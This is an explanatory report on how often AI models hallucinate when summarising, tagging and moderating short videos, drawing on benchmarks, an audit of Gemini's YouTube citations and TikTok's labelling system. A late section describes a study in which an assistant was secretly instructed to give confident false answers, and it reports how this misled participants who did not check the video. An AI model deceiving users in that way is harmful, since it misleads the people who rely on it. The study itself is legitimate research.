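The evidence is strongest for quick cuts. If every shot lasts half a second, sampling one frame per second misses about half of the shots. Google's *Video understanding* guide warns that this default rate may miss details when scenes change quickly. Google still suggests the fixed rate over the newer mode, in which Gemini chooses what to load, for clips under five minutes when a fast response matters. A platform that needs to summarise millions of short clips quickly might well choose it.

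Models can miss on-screen text because a caption that appears for half a second may fall between frames, and small letters may become unreadable when software reduces each frame to a few dozen tokens. Higher resolution helps models read fine text, according to Google's guide, but Gemini uses the lower setting for video by default. Missed text could plausibly affect summaries of social media clips, but *Moment-Video* doesn't measure this effect because Liu, Zhu and colleagues excluded videos that viewers need subtitles or sound to understand.

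Borrowed audio is common on TikTok, where people mime to songs, film dialogue or other users' recordings. A model could easily attribute the words to the person on screen, for example by reporting a film villain's speech as the opinion of the teenager miming to it. The experiments on conflicting sound and picture suggest that models would make this error, but it is still only plausible because the study that looked inside the models focused mainly on sounds other than speech.

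Jokes are hard for models because a punchline is usually unexpected, so a model's prior is least reliable at the moment that matters most. *VERHallu* tested this for physical comedy, where the evidence is visible, but in irony the words themselves mislead. If somebody films a collapsed cake and says "nailed it", a model can receive every frame and word correctly and still report that the cake was a success. The evidence for irony is only anecdotal, such as TikTok's description of a comedy sketch as a clever way to cut through water, which may be an error of this kind.

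### One wrong sentence, two causes

In an invented football clip, a striker shoots, the ball bounces off the post within 0.4 seconds, and he drops to his knees. The summary reads, "The striker scores and falls to his knees in celebration."

At one frame per second, there is a 60% chance that no frame shows the ball bouncing off the post. The goal in the summary comes from the model's prior, because people post clips of goals far more often than clips of near misses, and kneeling suits a celebration. The model could have written only that the striker shoots and kneels. If a frame had clearly shown the bounce, the prior might not have been enough to produce the error.

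In *NOAH*, Lee and colleagues found that models relied more on the narrative prior when they received fewer frames. Errors from sampling and priors therefore don't simply add up, because leaving out frames also increases the prior's influence.

A developer could investigate the football summary by running the model again at eight frames per second, which would capture the bounce in at least three frames. If the new summary describes a miss, the original error depended on having too few frames. If it still describes a goal, the model failed to use the evidence it had, and sampling even more frames would probably not help.

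## How often are AI video summaries wrong?

The most direct evidence is a 2026 audit of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, in which 3.7% to 18.7% of claims had no support in the YouTube video cited for them. Results differ widely between tests. GPT-4o, for example, scored 92% on one hallucination test and 9% on another. Error rates depend on what researchers count, which videos they choose and who judges the answers.

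### What a percentage counts

If one of a summary's ten claims is false, its error rate is 10% by claim, but a study that scores whole summaries will count it as wrong. Many tests score a model's answers to questions instead of its summaries.

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models with pairs of yes-or-no questions about 948 videos. Each pair has a basic question about the video and one that includes a false or unsupported detail. A model gets credit only if it answers both correctly, so it can't do well by answering yes every time.

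Annotators made the false details plausible, for example by replacing an object with one that looks similar. For some pairs, the researchers cut the last step from an instructional video and then asked about that step. It was still good advice, but it was no longer in the video. Larger models and more training data helped with basic visual details but did little for this kind of question.

Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the *VideoHallucer* leaderboard depends heavily on whether questions are scored singly or in pairs. It answered 83.6% of the basic questions and 42.3% of the false ones correctly, an average of 63%, but it got both questions right in only 37.8% of pairs. People got both right in 85% of pairs. The open model Video-LLaVA answered 95.1% of the basic questions correctly but only 20.3% of the false ones, because it said yes far too often. Its paired score was 17.8%, below the 25% that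 random guessing would average.

Even with paired questions, a model can sometimes answer correctly without the video. In *ARGUS*, Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o some of these pairs without the videos, and it got 32.5% of them right. In one category, which adds counterfactual details to questions about instructional videos, it got 61%. Some of the false details must therefore be implausible to anyone who knows the subject.

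### Why scores range from 9% to 92%

*VidHalluc* (Li, Im and Fazli, 2024) tested models on pairs of clips that look different but that a common type of visual encoder treats as similar in meaning. The question was whether a particular action was the main one in each clip. The right answer was yes for one clip and no for the other, and a model had to get both right. GPT-4o did so 81.2% of the time, and people did so 95.1% of the time.

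A second part of the test covers the order of events. The researchers joined two consecutive clips and asked models to put two actions in order, such as cleaning the sinks and putting down a bottle of blue liquid. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the best model, at 83.8%, compared with 90.2% for people. Most of the open models scored below 50%. In nearly half of the wrong answers, models reported only one of the two actions, which in a summary would be an omission rather than a hallucination.

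EventHallusion tests whether a familiar scene makes a model report a familiar event. It contains 397 short videos, according to *Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (2026). Of these, 109 show rare events throughout and 193 mix rare and common events. The other 95 come with questions that suggest something that never happens. Models answer yes-or-no questions about all three groups and describe the first two in their own words.

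*ELV-Halluc* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 YouTube videos that average 11 minutes and contain several separate events, such as the items in a news broadcast. Each event had a correct caption and two false versions of it, one with a detail from elsewhere in the same video and one with a detail that appeared nowhere in the video. Models had to say whether each caption was "totally correct", and earned a point for accepting the true caption and rejecting a false one.

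The table below gives the best scores that Huang and colleagues' survey lists for these four tests, next to GPT-4o's scores.

| Test | What earns a point | Best score in the survey | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoHallucer | Answering a basic and a false question correctly | 37.8% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 53.3% |
| VidHalluc | Recognising an action in one clip and its absence in a similar one | 81.2% (GPT-4o) | 81.2% |
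| EventHallusion | Not reporting an expected event that is absent | 91.9% (GPT-4o) | 91.9% |
| ELV-Halluc | Accepting a true caption and rejecting an altered one | 53.1% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 8.7% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that models handle some tasks well but struggle with fine-grained timing and with consistency over long videos. That is plausible, but the four "best" scores are weak evidence for it. GPT-4o had reached 53.3% on VideoHallucer by June 2024, well above the 37.8% given as the best score. The 91.9% is a single accuracy figure that the survey doesn't tie to any one of EventHallusion's groups or tasks. Lu and colleagues warn against comparing Gemini 2.5 Flash's 53.1% on ELV-Halluc with other models' scores, because Gemini wrote the first drafts of the correct captions, which people then corrected. The best of the other models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, scored 32.0%.

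GPT-4o's 8.7% score is well below the 25% expected from coin flips, so the model must usually have given the true and the false caption the same verdict. A model that rejected every caption would score zero without ever endorsing a false statement. The score therefore shows that GPT-4o couldn't tell the captions apart, but not that 91% of what it writes about long videos is false.

Lu and colleagues also estimated how many errors come from mixing up events. If a model falls for borrowed details more often than for invented ones, the extra errors probably come from having noticed the detail and attached it to the wrong event. Their measure is

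(accuracy with invented details − accuracy with borrowed details) ÷ (1 − accuracy with borrowed details).

Qwen2.5-VL-7B was about 22% accurate with invented details and 14% accurate with borrowed ones, so mixing up events accounts for roughly 9% of its errors on borrowed details. In four models examined more closely, this share rose with the number of events in the video but had no consistent relationship with the video's length. A model may therefore mix up events more in a two-minute compilation of many events than in a ten-minute lecture.

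These scores are for models released in 2024 and 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones. A supplement, *ELV-Halluc* (2026), reports that models that ranked high on Video-MME, a general test of video understanding, also ranked high on ELV-Halluc, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would mean identical rankings). But the correlation between Video-MME and avoiding mixed-up events was only 0.10. Stronger models may therefore score higher overall and still mix up events as often. Other changes can reduce this error. *EVA* (2026) reports a share of 5% for a video agent, compared with 8.8% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

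Newer models don't necessarily hallucinate less on every kind of question. In the tests from the previous section, Gemini 3.1 Pro still got most of *Moment-Video*'s questions wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older GPT-4o on *VERHallu*'s missing events.

### When models write their own descriptions

A model that passes a yes-or-no test may still write false descriptions. In an example from Rawal and colleagues, the open model LLaVA-OneVision correctly confirmed that a clip contained one chameleon, but described two when asked for a caption. Each test question directs the model to a particular detail, so the test can miss errors in other details that the model would include in a summary.

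ARGUS therefore scores free descriptions. Models described 500 videos, averaging 26 seconds, "in great detail". GPT-4o then judged each sentence against a description written by a person. A sentence counted as a hallucination if that description didn't support it. Sentences about actions could also be penalized for putting events in the wrong order.

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest (best) hallucination score, 41%. GPT-4o scored about 44% and the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro 48%. The score is a description's penalties divided by the largest penalty possible. Correct sentences about actions add very little to that maximum, so the score is not the share of sentences that are false.

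For descriptions of ordinary length, the score is generally higher than the share of unsupported sentences. For example, a ten-sentence description might have three unsupported sentences, three correct sentences about how things look, and four correct sentences about actions in the right order. The penalty is 3. The maximum penalty is 6.6, which is 6 for the unsupported sentences and the sentences about how things look, plus 0.1 for each of the six pairs of actions that could have been in the wrong order. The score is 3 ÷ 6.6, or 45%, although only 30% of the sentences are unsupported.

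A true sentence can also count against a model if the human-written reference description leaves out that detail. This probably doesn't happen often, because the reference descriptions average 477 words for 26 seconds of video. Human reviewers agreed with 91% of the judge's verdicts, and most disagreements concerned fine visual details. Changing the judge made little difference to how the models ranked.

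The same method measures omission by checking whether the model's description covers each sentence of the human one. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the model with the fewest hallucinations, had an omission score of about 60%, so it still left out much of the detail. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination score of 45%, close to the leaders, but an omission score of 85%, so it seems to have avoided errors partly by saying less.

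These omission scores would unfairly penalize a summary, which is supposed to leave things out. A good three-sentence summary of a cooking clip would omit most of a 477-word description. Omissions matter to viewers when they leave out something central, but ARGUS gives a missing car crash no more weight than a missing parked car.

### Eleven thousand claims about YouTube videos

All of these tests use videos and tasks that researchers prepared. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello (2026), in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*, instead examined a system that chose its own videos. They put 1,000 medical, 109 economic and 1,000 general questions to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which searched for YouTube videos, wrote answers and cited a video to support each claim.

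The researchers kept claims of at least 60 characters that cited a single video. This left 11,943 claim-video pairs: 7,084 medical, 779 economic and 4,080 general. They transcribed each video with Whisper and collected its title, description and upload date. Three language models, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.2, then separately judged whether this text supported the claim. The models could fail a claim that went beyond the text as contradicted, overstated or unverifiable, among other categories.

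All three judges reached the same verdict on 87.7% of the pairs, but they disagreed considerably about how many claims to reject.

| Judge | Claims rejected, depending on subject | Most common reason | Agreement with each of two human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.7% to 6.5% | Unverifiable detail | 80% and 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.8% to 6.0% | Unverifiable detail | 90% and 95% |
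| GPT-5.2 | 12.2% to 18.7% | Overstatement | 82% and 94% |

The headline range of 3.7% to 18.7% reflects differences in both judge and subject. The low end is Grok's figure for medical claims, and the high end is GPT-5.2's for general claims. The choice of judge matters more than the subject, since neither of the lenient judges rejected more than 6.5% of the claims in any subject.

Gemini 2.5 Pro overstated a claim from a video about retinoblastoma, an eye cancer. The speaker says that a faulty gene causes about 40% of cases and that the fault can be inherited or acquired. Gemini wrote that about 40% of cases come from a mutation passed down from a parent. The percentage is right, but Gemini left out acquired mutations. That error could alarm a parent who is deciding whether to have another child.

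Unverifiable claims add a specific detail, such as a date or a name, that isn't in the video's text. They accounted for 58% to 82% of the two lenient judges' rejections, depending on the subject. Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello suggest that the model fills in such details from its general knowledge, as in the earlier tomato-watering example. Their results fit this explanation but don't prove it, because the audit covered only the system's output. A claim might also fail because Gemini cited the wrong video for it.

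Contradictions accounted for only 4% to 19% of rejections. That may be too low, because the judges categorised rejections inconsistently. In a video about autism research, the speaker says that about 19% of people in a study belonged to a certain subtype. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the figure as 14%, which looks like a contradiction, but none of the three judges labelled it as one. The judges' verdicts of supported or unsupported are more trustworthy than the reasons they gave.

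### Which judge is closest to the truth

Two annotators checked the judges on samples of 102 and 101 claims. They agreed on 87.8% of the 49 claims they both labelled. Of the judges, Gemini 3 Flash agreed most with both annotators. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, while Grok accepted 14 that the same annotator rejected.

This favours the lower part of the range, but not decisively. The researchers balanced both samples so that Gemini 3 Flash had accepted about half of the claims in each, whereas in the full audit it accepted about 95%. Whether the true rate is closer to Gemini's 4% to 6% or GPT-5.2's 12% to 19% depends mainly on how many of the claims Gemini accepted in the full audit are unsupported.

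The second annotator found no errors among about 50 accepted claims, but a sample that small is also compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6%. If even 5% of the accepted claims were wrong, Gemini's overall figure would roughly double. A few hundred more human labels on claims that Gemini accepted and GPT-5.2 rejected would resolve much of this uncertainty.

### What unsupported claims have in common

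Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello also looked for features that predict an unsupported claim. They ran a separate logistic regression for each judge and subject to estimate how the odds of an error change with each feature when the others stay the same.

The best predictors of rejection were how closely a claim matched the transcript in meaning and how many of its noun phrases appeared in the video's text. Both were significant in all nine analyses. For noun phrases, the coefficients ran from −1.6 to −3.1, so a claim whose noun phrases all appear in the text has about 80% to 95% lower odds of rejection than a claim with none of them there. Ten extra words raised the odds of rejection by at least a third and at most slightly more than doubled them, depending on the judge and subject.

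Similarity to the video's title did not consistently protect against errors, and video length had no significant effect in the main analysis. Matching names helped for economic and general claims but not for medical ones, most of which contain no names.

These features explain only a small part of the variation between claims, so they can't reliably identify bad claims on their own. Part of the pattern may also come from the method of checking rather than from errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges saw only text, so they would tend to reject a true claim about something visible but unspoken, and such a claim would also share few words with the transcript.

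### Claims that only the pictures support

The most obvious objection to the audit is that it relies on text. If a doctor points to a diagram labelled "14%" without reading the number aloud, a correct claim about the number will look invented to anyone who has only the transcript.

The researchers tested this by giving Gemini 3 Flash the video itself, along with the text, for 1,028 pairs. They chose the pairs so that half had originally counted as supported. After technical failures, 997 remained, and the judge now accepted 624 of them (62.6%). Without any change it would have accepted about 499, so the net gain was about 125 supported claims, or a quarter of the roughly 499 that had counted as unsupported.

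The objection is therefore partly right. If a quarter of all rejections were mistakes of this kind, the range would fall from 3.7%–18.7% to about 2.8%–14%. This is only a rough illustration, because the sample was not random and GPT-5.2, which produced the high figures, was not part of the recheck. Pictures are also less likely to justify an overstated claim, such as one that turns "might" into "will", than to supply a missing number.

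The video may not explain all of the 125 changed verdicts. A judge may accept claims more readily when given more material, or may give a different verdict on a second run. Repeating the text-only check on the same pairs would have shown how many verdicts change without the video. Most of the rejected claims remained unsupported even with the video.

### From one claim to a whole summary

Even a small error rate per claim can give a long summary a high chance of containing an error. If each claim has probability *p* of being unsupported and errors are independent, a summary with *n* claims contains at least one unsupported claim with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

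If each claim has a 3.7% chance of being wrong and errors are independent, a ten-claim summary has a 31% chance (1 − 0.963¹⁰) of containing at least one error. At an error rate of 18.7% per claim, that chance is 87% (1 − 0.813¹⁰). For a three-claim summary, the chances fall to 11% and 46%.

Errors in one summary are probably not independent. If a model mistakes a man cleaning a stove for a cook, it may also invent a dish, an ingredient and a reason for the flame, while its claims about an easier video may all be right. At the same overall error rate, clustered errors affect fewer summaries than independent errors would, but each affected summary contains more of them.

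Suppose a model misinterprets one video in ten, gets 37% of its claims about those videos wrong, and makes no errors about the rest. The average error rate is still 3.7% per claim, but only about 10% of ten-claim summaries contain an error, instead of the 31% expected if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where all ten claims in a summary are either right or wrong together, only 3.7% of summaries contain an error. At the strictest error rate in the audit, that extreme case would put errors in 18.7% of summaries instead of 87%.

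Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello analysed claims one at a time and did not report how errors were distributed across answers. Their public dataset includes the original query for each claim, so someone could group the claims by answer and measure directly how much the errors cluster.

### Why this is not the error rate under ordinary posts

None of these figures can be applied to the summaries that platforms show under people's videos. The hallucination tests use questions and altered captions designed to make models err, and often videos chosen for the same purpose. They are useful for comparing models or finding weaknesses, but they deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. A score of 38% on such questions is weak evidence of how a model would describe a typical holiday clip.

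The audit may not show how often summaries of ordinary posts are wrong. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose videos to answer factual questions, so its sources probably include many people explaining things clearly to a camera. A random set of TikTok posts would contain more quick cuts, borrowed audio, jokes and silent clips, which are probably harder for the reasons given in the previous section. The audited texts were also answers that cited videos, not summaries of a video that somebody had already opened. A platform may use a smaller, cheaper model, or give its model fewer frames.

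The audit also didn't look for omissions, such as a speaker's main warning that an answer leaves out.

A platform could measure its own error rate fairly easily. It would draw a random sample of published summaries, weighted by views if it wanted to reflect what people read, and split them into claims. People with access to the full video, including its sound, would check each claim and separately note whether the summary left out anything central. If about 5% of claims were wrong, checking about 1,800 would give the rate to within about one percentage point, though the margin would be wider if errors cluster within summaries. An outside researcher could do the same only where the summaries are public and the platform offers some way to sample them at random.

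## What changes when the output is a label?

A label is usually a word or two that other software acts on, so a wrong one affects how the platform handles a video more than what people read about it. It can keep the video out of search results, attach a shopping link to it or count against it under the platform's rules, and the person who posted the video may never find out. A false summary is easier to notice because it appears beside the video, where a viewer can compare the two.

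### Tags that feed a recommender

*Who You Are Matters* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tagging system that researchers at the Chinese company Kuaishou tested on a video platform with more than half a billion daily users. The system processes 3 million videos a day. A language model writes tags for a video's topics and for the kinds of people who might like it. The recommender then uses tags to help choose six videos from 120 candidates.

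The model constantly makes up new tags. The platform had about 50 million topic tags and was gaining 3.8 million a day, so the researchers selected about 21,000 that covered enough of the videos.

A model tagged one clip of a beach and a resort "Vacation and Travel". It explained that the setting suggests the video "may relate to holidays and travel", but the tag leaves out that uncertainty. If the clip is about coastal erosion, the recommender could still send it to people planning a holiday.

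Trained reviewers scored the tags of 191 videos. The system got 0.88 for accuracy and 0.65 for completeness, compared with 0.85 and 0.75 for GPT-4o. The reviewers scored accuracy leniently, counting only obvious errors, such as a tag based on words in the title that were unrelated to the video. The lower completeness score reflects missing tags, the equivalent of omissions in a summary.

Summaries can also go to recommenders instead of viewers. In *Describe What You See with Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025), researchers fed recommenders model-written descriptions of videos.

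Moderation labels are easier to notice because they can have visible consequences. TikTok said in a report to California that it tells people when it removes their content, gives the reason and lets them appeal. They can also appeal if TikTok makes a video ineligible for recommendation. These notices and appeals don't help someone whose video merely reaches the wrong audience because of a bad topic tag.

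### Is a wrong label a hallucination?

A free-form tag is in effect a one-word claim about the video, so tagging a cooking clip "blender" when it has no blender is a hallucination in the same sense as a false sentence.

A label may name the wrong brand. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models Map Logos to Text via Semantic Entanglement*, found that models produce brand names for logos that contain no words, often because of their priors. This helps when the logo is famous and the name is right, but a model could also give an unknown company's logo the name of a well-known brand. Text on the screen can mislead models too. In an example from *When Text Hijacks Vision* (2026), the text names Brunswick, but the logo on the bowling alley's wall is AMF's.

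A model that chooses from a fixed list can't invent a category, but it can choose the wrong one, and researchers often call this hallucination too. For example, *Understanding and Benchmarking the Trustworthiness in Multimodal LLMs for Video Understanding* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures "hallucination in videos" by how often models choose the right answer. The term makes sense here because a wrong choice can imply that a video shows something it doesn't, as when a model labels a video of an empty beach "sexually suggestive".

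But some wrong labels come from misapplying the rule. One of TikTok's rules on body exposure depends on whether clothing reveals an "inverted V" below or between the breasts. The short definition has 26 words, and the expanded one has nearly 1,000. A model could identify the neckline correctly and still misapply the definition, as a new moderator might. Calling that error a hallucination would suggest that the model had misperceived the video.

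It therefore makes sense to reserve "hallucination" for labels that imply something false or unsupported about the video, and to call other wrong labels misclassifications. The label alone often doesn't show which kind of error occurred. Counting false flags (innocent videos marked as violations) and missed violations is a more practical way to measure a moderation system, since neither count requires knowing the cause of the error.

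### TikTok's automated labeller

*Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes how TikTok is replacing some of the people who label videos for rule violations. The paper covers four issues: sexually suggestive content, poor-quality content (such as static images or videos without sound), clickbait, and inappropriate promotion (such as misleading or overhyped advertising).

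TikTok first trained a separate classifier for each issue on 1 million to 5 million videos that people had labelled, about 10% of which were violations. Each classifier receives sampled frames, the title, on-screen text and a transcript, and returns a probability that the video breaks the rule.

The researchers also built a more flexible system around a single language model that they had trained further on short videos. It checks the rules piece by piece, because the full guidelines can run to tens of thousands of words. Sexually suggestive content, for instance, has 17 subcategories, and violating any one is enough to flag the video. The model works as an agent, so it can decide to use tools to consult labelled examples, read a longer definition or enlarge part of a frame.

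Using the classifier first and giving its uncertain cases to the agent produced the best results. The table shows accuracy on test sets in which roughly half the videos were violations.

| Issue | GPT-5 | Classifier | Agent | Classifier and agent | Violations the combination missed | Its flags that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually suggestive | 73.4% | 71.0% | 79.0% | 82.4% | 24.9% | 11.5% |
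| Poor quality | 80.1% | 93.9% | 86.8% | 96.0% | 5.0% | 3.4% |
| Clickbait | 72.2% | 65.6% | 74.2% | 78.4% | 20.7% | 29.9% |

The combination beat GPT-5 on all three issues, but this is weak evidence that a specialised model is necessary, because GPT-5 ran without the agent's examples and tools. TikTok's own model scored only 60.2% on sexually suggestive content, well below GPT-5, when it also ran without them and the guidelines were not broken up. Breaking up the guidelines raised that to 71.3%, and adding examples raised it to 78.1%. A general model might benefit from the same additions, and developers have released much stronger ones since GPT-5.

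### Which videos still go to people

TikTok sets two thresholds for the model's probability that a video breaks a rule. It accepts the label "violation" above the upper threshold and "no violation" below the lower one. A person labels any video in between. If that person disagrees with the model, a second person casts the deciding vote.

This is the procedure for issues with fairly clear rules, such as clickbait, where one person used to label each video. For sexually suggestive content, which normally requires two people, the model replaces one of them and another person settles any disagreement. TikTok doesn't use a second model for this because it tends to give the same label as the first.

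Chen and colleagues report that the system reduced human work by 27% for sexually suggestive content, 52% for clickbait and 85% for inappropriate promotion. The estimated cost savings were 25%, 48% and 79% with models running on TikTok's own computers. The 85% reduction is the hardest to assess because the paper gives no accuracy figures for the agent on inappropriate promotion.

These reductions are meant to leave labels at least as good as people's, which are far from perfect. For sexually suggestive content, people scored 0.730 on F1, a measure that combines the share of violations found with the share of flags that are right (1 is perfect). A search over possible thresholds found that the model could in theory do 38.2% of the work on this issue without falling below that score.

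TikTok uses the labels to measure how common violations are and to train the smaller models that monitor the platform. Creators have some protection from a single bad label because it does not directly remove a video, and the smaller models have their own review and appeal stages. A repeated error is more worrying because the smaller models may learn it and apply it to many more videos.

Some errors occur because the labeller doesn't process the whole video. It gets 16 frames per video, so it can miss fast movements between them. It also doesn't process sound, so it can miss moaning or fail to notice that a video is silent. Chen and colleagues describe these cases as relatively rare.

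Errors also vary by language. When checking for sexually suggestive content, the agent wrongly flagged 8.6% of innocent videos overall, but 13.2% in the worst of the five largest language groups. The researchers say a model might mistake regional dress and slang for violations. They want a broader audit before TikTok lets the model decide more cases alone.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Accuracy on a balanced test can be very misleading when violations are rare. Suppose a labeller checks 1 million videos, of which 1% break a rule. It catches 95% of the 10,000 violations (9,500). It also clears 98% of the other 990,000 videos and wrongly flags the remaining 19,800. Only 32% of the 29,300 videos it flags break the rule.

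The labeller is right almost 98% of the time, but one that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time. Catching every violation would add only 500 correct flags. Halving the false flags would help much more, raising the share of flags that are correct from 32% to 49%.

Pinterest faces this problem when it uses a language model to estimate how many views go to content that breaks its rules. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) calculate that if 0.1% of views go to violations, even a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags wrong. They therefore adjust their prompts mainly to reduce false positives, as long as the model still finds enough violations. They add that these false positives are rarely harmless posts and usually come close to breaking the rule.

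If the platform knows the labeller's error rates, it can correct the total. In the example, the labeller flags 2.93% of videos, almost three times the true share. Subtracting the false-positive rate and dividing by the difference between the two rates gives the true share, (2.93% − 2%) ÷ (95% − 2%) = 1%. This correction doesn't identify the 19,800 wrongly flagged videos.

The same arithmetic makes TikTok's results less reassuring. On sexually suggestive content, the agent alone caught 67.5% of violations and wrongly flagged 8.6% of innocent videos. If only 1% of videos were violations, about 7% of the videos it flagged would be violations. This illustration is pessimistic, because the test may contain unusually difficult innocent videos and TikTok doesn't rely on the agent alone, but it shows why the company still needs people.

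### Sending only the uncertain cases to people

Suppose the platform in the example can have people check 20,000 of the million videos, and it chooses the ones with the least certain labels. The benefit depends on how many of the labeller's 20,300 errors are among those 20,000 videos. The table assumes that the people checking make no mistakes.

| What people check | Checks | False flags left | Missed violations left |
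|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 19,800 | 500 |
| Every flagged video | 29,300 | 0 | 500 |
| Uncertain videos, containing 80% of each kind of error | 20,000 | 3,960 | 100 |
| Uncertain videos, containing 50% of each kind of error | 20,000 | 9,900 | 250 |
| Every video | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0 |

At one minute per video, checking the uncertain cases takes about 333 hours, compared with nearly 16,700 hours for all the videos. It can also catch missed violations, which checking only flagged videos cannot do. But checking every flagged video would take only about 490 hours and remove all the false flags. If a false flag can make somebody lose their audience, the extra 155 hours may well be worth it.

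After people check the uncertain cases, the remaining errors are those the model made with high confidence. In the better case there are 4,060 of them, and nobody reviews those videos unless someone complains. Widening the uncertain range would catch some of these errors but give reviewers more work. It would do little about a model that confidently mistakes a regional style of dress for a violation. Human review therefore depends heavily on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a later section explains how to measure this.

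TikTok checks a random sample of the labels it accepts automatically, at the same rate as it checks labels assigned by people. This can reveal a pattern of confident errors, though it corrects only those in the sample. A platform should sample flags and clearances separately. In the better case above, about a third of the confident flags are wrong, but only about one in 10,000 of the confident clearances is. A single sample of all the labels would be almost entirely correct clearances, so the system could easily appear accurate even though many of its flags are wrong.

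### From describing videos to identifying products

TikTok responded to its absurd AI overviews in May 2026 by limiting them to products, which guards against some errors. A feature that can only identify or suggest products can't claim that a dancer is hitting herself with a rubber chicken, reverse the order of two events or misreport what somebody said. It can also show nothing when a video contains no recognisable product, whereas a feature that describes every video must produce text for each one.

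Narrowing the task also removes the accurate descriptions, including those that McMahon reported the BBC had seen. If the original fault was damaged input or text attached to the wrong videos, the narrower task would not have fixed it. The system would then name the wrong product, an error people are less likely to notice or share than a dancer described as blueberries. TikTok has published no error rates for either version.

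Models can misidentify products. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on 1,859 photos of products taken by blind and low-vision people. The best model, GPT-4.1, identified the product, brand and variety correctly in 98% of the clear photos but only 75% of those with problems such as blur, bad framing or rotation. It identified a badly framed pack of Sprite Zero as Dr Pepper Zero, and the other three models identified it as Pepsi. The percentages don't carry over to TikTok, because the study used photos and the models are no longer new. A video may also show the product more clearly in another frame, but phone clips are often blurred or badly framed too. A mistaken brand name is also much more believable than a mistaken reference to a bowl of blueberries.

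Even a correct identification can be harmful. In September 2025, TikTok was testing a tool that offered to "Find Similar" when a viewer paused a video. In *TikTok is tagging videos from Gaza with TikTok Shop products*, Sato described using it on footage of a Palestinian woman searching the rubble of her home for her family. The tool picked out her dress, head covering and handbag and suggested similar items for sale. TikTok had warned users that results might be "inaccurate or irrelevant" and let them turn the feature off for their own posts. Neither measure addressed the problem of shopping links appearing on such footage at all. TikTok said the feature "should not have appeared on these videos".

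A platform needs another label to identify videos of war and disaster before it can automatically keep shopping links off them. If the labeller missed 5% of these videos, the missed ones could still carry advertisements for the victims' clothes.

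## Do wrong summaries mislead people who can watch the video?

Wrong AI answers and summaries mislead people who could check them, mainly because many don't watch the part of the video that would correct the error. In one 2026 experiment, people who had a deceptive AI assistant and skipped that part answered about 20% of questions correctly. In another, people who watched a clip and then read a false description of a road sign in it a day or two later often misremembered the sign. The researchers planted the errors in both experiments, so the results don't show how much harm AI summaries do in ordinary use.

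### An assistant that began giving false answers

Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026), in *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, asked 917 people in the United States and Britain nine questions each about YouTube videos, or 8,253 questions in total. In each of three rounds, a participant got three videos on one topic and one question about each video. The topics were the 2025 robbery at the Louvre, the history of the Olympics and the loss of the Titan submersible. One question was how long after the museum opened the robbery happened. Some people got videos of less than a minute and others got videos of one to five minutes. Everyone could watch as much or as little as they liked.

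The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first had only the videos. The second also had a helpful chat assistant, Gemini 3 Flash, which had processed the same videos. The third had the videos and the same assistant, but in the final round the researchers secretly instructed it to give plausible wrong answers. They told it to change numbers, reverse the order of events or attribute actions to the wrong person, and never to hedge.

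Participants counted as having watched the answer if they played more than half of the segment containing it before responding. The table shows the share of correct answers for the longer videos. Some figures are calculated from differences the paper reports.

| | Watched the segment | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 86% | 50% |
| Helpful AI | 93% | 85% |
| Deceptive AI | 81% | 17% |

The pattern was similar for the short videos. Correct help raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points among people who watched the segment and 27 points among those who didn't. The deceptive assistant lowered it by 9 and 29 points, respectively.

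People who skipped the segment and had no AI still got about half of the answers right, perhaps because they remembered the news, picked up the answer elsewhere or guessed well. The deceptive assistant therefore caused people to answer many questions wrongly that they would otherwise have got right.

Watching the video gave people good but incomplete protection against being misled. Someone can play a segment, miss the relevant number, then ask the assistant and accept its answer.

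The people in the two columns aren't similar, because participants decided for themselves whether to watch. Without AI, the people who skipped a segment may have been the least careful. With AI, many more people skipped it, probably including some who would otherwise have watched closely and answered well. Part of the 35-point gain among people who didn't watch may therefore come from this change in who skipped, rather than from what the assistant told them.

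### Confidence that didn't fall

Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 5, averaging about 4.5 in every condition. They were slightly less confident when they hadn't watched the segment, but having an assistant, even a deceptive one, made almost no difference. Møller and colleagues call this overreliance, which means accepting an AI's wrong answer when it could have been checked. A viewer who feels sure of an assistant's answer has little reason to open the video.

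People may also underestimate how much AI text affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants read AI summaries alongside user reviews and mostly said they preferred the reviews. They ranked the AI summaries as the more influential source about half as often as they were. Those summaries weren't about videos, but the finding suggests that people who are sceptical of AI in general can still absorb a particular claim from it.

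Participants in Møller's experiment relied on the assistant more over time. In the helpful condition with longer videos, they used only the assistant for 37% of questions in the first round and 59% in the third. Practice alone doesn't explain this, because people without AI watched the relevant segment almost as often at the end (70%) as at the start (73%). After two rounds of mostly correct answers, people probably decided that checking was a waste of time.

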